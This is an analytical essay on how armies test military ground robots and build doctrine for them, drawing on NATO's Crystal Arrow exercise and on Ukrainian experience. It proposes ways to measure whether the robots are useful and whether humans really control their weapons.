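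In a demonstration, the organisers choose the route and decide how the enemy will respond. They can show that a robot can cross a field and fire its gun, but not what happens after the enemy has watched it and dug a ditch overnight. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 therefore requires tests to provide confidence that weapons with autonomous functions will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

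A scripted enemy is useful for comparing two ways of stopping a drone, because both can be tested against identical attacks. *JATEC’s Ukrainian experts advise NATO on countering drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a NATO trial in which Ukrainian experts made sure the crews playing the enemy kept strictly to their flight plans. But a crew that has to follow a flight plan cannot exploit a gap it notices in the defences.

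The U.S. military's Millennium Challenge exercise in 2002 showed how organisers can take away an opponent's freedom. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who played the enemy commander, used missiles and small boats to sink 16 American ships in a simulation. The organisers restored the ships and continued, because thousands of real troops were waiting to train. They later restricted what Van Riper's side could do. An article in War on the Rocks on the lessons of such events advises designers never to mix a seminar war game, an experiment and a real-world exercise, because the combination has too many variables to analyse any of them properly.

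Swedish-led forces handled a similar setback better in May 2026, during the exercise Aurora 26. Kyiv Independent's *Meet Ukrainian drone team that demolished NATO forces in war game* (2026) reports that 15 Ukrainian soldiers played the enemy, with only six in the field at a time. They used aerial drones to find and "destroy" armoured vehicles long before the vehicles reached their target. The pilots say they began to lose count after 30. After losing half their vehicles, the Swedish-led attackers discussed what had gone wrong so that they could try again. A doctrine writer would learn most from comparing the two attempts.

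### Crystal Arrow

In the same month, Latvian troops tried out ground robots against a human opponent. Their exercise, Crystal Arrow, ran from 5 to 15 May and involved about 2,500 soldiers. Its main purpose was to practise a brigade's defence, according to the Latvian National Armed Forces' *Simultaneous exercises of the NATO Multinational Brigade Latvia* (2026).

One battalion, under Lt. Col. Andris Brūveris, attacked another from the same brigade. The attackers had ground robots as well as aerial drones, while the defenders had only aerial drones. A NATO general told C4ISRNET (2026) that the imbalance was deliberate, so that the defenders would learn what the threat was and how to counter it. Brūveris relied on Ukrainian veterans for training and tactics, and his soldiers spent two or three days learning to use the machines.

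Brūveris relied most on the Ark-1, a four-wheeled robot that weighs 12 kilograms and can carry a 15-kilogram anti-tank mine at up to 40 kilometres an hour. Some of the soldiers had mocked it as a toy in training. On 11 May, after two days of reconnaissance, the attackers used it to scout up to 15 kilometres away, even when the wind was too strong for aerial drones. They also used it to blow up a defended road obstacle and hit enemy positions. By Brūveris's account, the attackers pushed back the defenders' flanks without their own soldiers coming into direct contact.

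The defenders did not expect an attack along the ground. They had never faced ground robots, and wind that kept aerial drones away no longer protected them from observation.

Brūveris concluded that Latvia needs ground robots for everything from reconnaissance to strikes. As proof of their value, he said his company commanders kept asking when they would get back the robots that had left for a demonstration. He also learned to plan an advance around tree cover, because dense forest interfered with the Starlink satellite link. *Ukraine's Ark Robotics UGV used in NATO's Crystal Arrow exercise* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that the Ark-1 has a direct control range of only 500 metres without satellite navigation, so the 15-kilometre scouting trips presumably depended on that link.

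The exercise is good evidence that ground robots can surprise a competent battalion, but much weaker evidence of how they will do against one that expects them. The public accounts come mostly from Brūveris, NATO officers and the manufacturers, and include neither losses nor a comparable attack without ground robots. They also conflict on what the robots did. Rozouvan reports that all seven served as one-way attack weapons, while Brūveris also described resupply and casualty evacuation. *Ukraine UGV ‘Simba’ rolls out of the shadows in NATO Baltic exercise* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that one model, the Simba, mainly carried supplies.

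Conditions were also easier than in Ukraine. The Simba's maker told Breaking Defense that the robots worked by day, whereas many missions in Ukraine run at night to avoid enemy drones. TASS (2026), the Russian state news agency, quoted a Canadian reporter who saw drones flying one at a time on 11 May. The observation is believable, although TASS has an obvious interest in belittling NATO.

The demonstration for visitors took robots out of an unfinished trial, a small example of the mixing of demonstrations and trials that War on the Rocks warns against. Repeating the attack a few days later against the same defenders, now forewarned, would have been more useful.

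### Measuring usefulness and the human role separately

A trial like Crystal Arrow needs separate measurements of whether the robots are useful and whether people are really making the decisions.

Bidochko would judge usefulness mainly by the hours of human exposure avoided. Testers can calculate this as

*hours people would have spent in danger without robots − hours they still spent in danger with them.*

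The first figure requires an honest guess at what the unit would otherwise have done. The second should include everyone who loads a robot, drags it out of a ditch or operates it within the enemy's reach.

Testers should also record completed missions as a share of those started, or a unit can improve its total by choosing easy runs. They should measure repair time from the breakdown until the robot is ready for another mission, and separately count robots that never return to service. Otherwise, a unit that abandons its most badly damaged robots will seem faster at repairs than one that fixes them. NATO reported that one unit's Simba went 384 kilometres before its first scheduled maintenance, but that distance is little help in estimating repair time.

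The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is a starting point for testing the human role. It requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret what a system does, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. It also lists workload, but defines this as how much work the *system* can handle, so testers need a separate measure of the operator's workload. The manual does not yet apply to generative AI, so it would not cover a robot that uses a large language model to interpret a captain's order.

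Three measures would show most of what a commander needs to know:

- **Time per decision.** Testers compare the time operators have with the time a proper check takes, especially in the busiest ten minutes.
- **Correct overrulings.** Testers count how many of the machine's mistakes the operators catch, and how often they reject good advice. To do this, testers have to know the right answers, so they should plant some of the mistakes themselves.
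- **Corrected orders.** Testers count how often somebody has to change an order after the robot has set off because it was unclear or incomplete. A low number can also mean that nobody noticed the problem, so testers should occasionally change the mission halfway through and see who updates the robot.

In an invented example, a company spends two weeks on exercise with supply robots and armed robots. The supply robots start 120 runs and complete 108. Each completed run replaces 12 walks that would each have put a soldier in danger for an hour and a half, so the completed runs avoid 1,944 hours of danger in total. Soldiers still spend 144 hours in danger loading and recovering the robots.

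The armed robots' software makes 400 recommendations to fire. In 360 cases the target is an enemy soldier. In the other 40 it is a friendly soldier, somebody playing a civilian, or somebody trying to surrender. The operators reject only ten recommendations, and four of those rejections are correct.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Supply runs completed | 108 of 120 (90%) |
| Hours of exposure avoided | 1,800 |
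| Typical repair time | 5 hours |
| Typical time per firing decision | 9 seconds, when a proper check takes 30 |
| Machine's mistakes that operators caught | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Good recommendations that operators rejected | 6 of 360 (2%) |
| Orders corrected after the robot set off | 21 of 60 (35%) |

The last four rows show that humans hardly control the guns, although the first three would make a commander want more robots. The operators approved 36 wrongful shots and prevented four, but they also let six enemies go. If every error counts equally, the operators made 42 errors and the software alone would have made 40. But preventing four wrongful shots matters more than letting six enemies go, so testers should always report the two kinds of error separately.

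The good results come from the supply robots and the bad ones mostly from the armed robots, which a single overall score would not show. The company could keep its supply robots and lock the guns until it has more operators and clearer orders. If the operators then had 35 seconds per decision and caught 30 of the 40 mistakes, ten wrongful shots would remain, which is a big improvement but still far too many for live ammunition.

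These results apply to one version of the software, so the company has to repeat at least the planted mistakes after every major update.

### Learning from somebody else's battle

An army can also learn from a war it is not fighting, as the U.S. Army tried to do with the Khartiia brigade's robot assault near Lyptsi. Boyer assessed the attack for the intelligence staff of the Army's Training and Doctrine Command in *Ukraine’s Uncrewed Air and Ground Systems Teaming Marks a Watershed Moment* (June 2025), and recommended pairing ground robots with aerial drones, studying the terrain in detail, and using AI to help robots navigate and find targets. Engineer units could also use robots with mine-detonating rollers or explosive charges to clear a path.

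Boyer worked from press reports, and the attack supports some of this advice better than the rest. The advice on terrain has the strongest support, because mud stopped two of the robots and Russian fire destroyed none. The advice to pair aerial drones with ground robots is also well founded, since the drones found targets for the robots. But Boyer's evidence on AI comes from a general study of Ukrainian forces rather than from the attack. The assessment also describes operators controlling several machines each, whereas the officers' accounts suggest that each machine had its own operator. The advice on clearing mines is based on Ukraine's failed offensive of 2023. It looks better now, because Ukrainian robots have since cleared mines on a large scale in Operation Vivaldi.

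Boyer also takes the lack of losses to Russian fire as a sign that the brigade had suppressed Russian air defences. Suppressing air defences would not explain why the ground robots survived, since air defences do not shoot at them. An assessment like this is a good source of rules, but the Army should test them before putting them in a manual.

### Revising doctrine faster

The U.S. Army used to take years to revise a manual. It now gives soldiers new drones in stages and quickly updates its doctrine based on their experience, according to the Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance'* (2026). In March 2025, the Army added an instruction to FM 3-0, its main operations manual, to "make contact with sensors, unmanned systems, or the smallest element possible". Sending machines first thus became at least an option in approved doctrine.

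The detailed guidance came later. In March 2026 the Army was still finishing a techniques publication on small drones and revising another on defending against them. Both concern aircraft, so a platoon leader with ground robots still had little guidance beyond a principle.

Learning by doing suits supply robots better than armed ones, because a unit should not work out the rules for firing on people by trial and error.

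Doctrine writers are also using generative AI. Stenson (2026), in *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force*, describes a tool that searches hundreds of texts for historical examples, a task that could once take days. Another tool produced three paragraphs on an idea, and the writers kept one sentence. Lt. Col. Scott McMahan, who helped plan the programme, compares AI to a resourceful young officer who may not know everything.

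AI has already written a question for a doctrine test from an outdated manual, and only the user's expertise caught the mistake. The directorate's head, Richard Creed, says that people will review every line AI produces. This is the right rule, but it has the same weakness as having an operator approve each target. A tired reviewer who has found nothing wrong in 200 lines may barely read the next one. The directorate could plant a few errors in drafts, as testers do with operators, and measure how many its reviewers catch.

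Faster revision will also leave more outdated copies in circulation. Each rule about robots could therefore include a date, the evidence behind it and the conditions in which units tested it. Figures such as waiting times could go in a short annex that the Army revises every few months. Any change that lets an armed robot do more would still need a full review.

AI can do little to speed up the slowest steps, which are testing a rule and teaching it to the whole army. Since 2023, NATO's lessons centre, JALLC (2025), has produced three reports on the war in Ukraine to make exercises more realistic. The latest full report is classified, so many of the soldiers who could use it will not see it.

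Robots may soon arrive faster. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star general or admiral, because the Pentagon's purchasing could not keep up with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for the command, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. If the command buys robots faster without also paying for trials and instructors, the gap between equipment and doctrine will grow.

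### Whether Ukraine's experience transfers

Most of the evidence on ground robots in combat comes from the war in Ukraine, and RUSI cautions that NATO armies should not automatically copy Ukrainian practice. Ukraine in 2025 was preparing tired, hastily trained forces to wear down an attacker along a fixed front, while NATO was preparing its best troops to retake lost ground in 2028. RUSI also acknowledges that its figures for low losses in well-planned attacks come from only two commanders.

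Bidochko similarly ties the estimate of 30 per cent fewer losses to Ukraine's circumstances, including its shortage of soldiers and its units' repeated use of the same supply routes under constant drone surveillance. An army that can safely drive a lorry to its forward companies would be foolish to unload three tonnes of supplies into 12 robots.

Robots can be just as useful on a shorter supply line, because their usefulness depends on how much of the line the enemy can watch and hit. According to C4ISRNET's *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around autonomous zone* (2026), drones and artillery can make movement deadly 15 kilometres or more from the front in parts of Ukraine. A Baltic brigade might have a supply line of only 20 kilometres, most of it within that range. Robots would suit it well, because the trips would be short and the army could prepare routes, hiding places and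 radio masts on its own soil before a war. Bidochko argues that small states on NATO's eastern border, which have few soldiers to spare, should put robotic resupply into doctrine promptly.

Terrain changes the details of the doctrine more than its general argument. Crystal Arrow showed that a robot that works in open Ukrainian country can lose its satellite link under Latvian trees. But trees also hide robots from the air, so forest may make them both harder to control and easier to protect. Only local trials can show which effect is greater.

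Expeditions are the hardest case, because spare parts, mechanics and communications have to travel with the robots. A brigade that lost two robots a day, the low end of the Ukrainian manufacturer's estimate, would need 60 replacements in a month. If a supply ship arrived every ten days, the brigade would need 20 spare robots ashore to last between deliveries.

One small mission, however, suggests that robots can take part in a landing. In July 2026, a Ukrainian uncrewed boat carried an armed robot to the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where the robot drove ashore and engaged targets, according to the Ukrainian brigade that carried out the mission. Commandos had raided the same place in person two years earlier. Because a brief raid needs no workshop or daily deliveries, the mission provides little evidence about how robots would perform in a month-long campaign.

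Rules on human control may be the hardest to transfer from Ukraine to NATO. NATO wants sensors in one country to trigger weapons in another, but Brig. Gen. Chris Gent of its land command told C4ISRNET that member states differ on whether autonomous sensors may fire weapons at all. Unlike a Ukrainian brigade, which works under one government's rules, a multinational brigade would have to settle which country's officer approves a shot when the sensor, the robot and the target are in three different places.

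RUSI nevertheless expects the phased method of the best Ukrainian units to last. Bidochko thinks the system around the robots transfers best, including common standards, shared data, trained operators and repair close to the front. Both are more likely to suit other armies than a Ukrainian figure for losses or robots per brigade. An army that borrows a Ukrainian rule should write down why it worked there, for example that enemy drones had made the road too dangerous for lorries. Its commanders can then check whether the same is true of their own roads.
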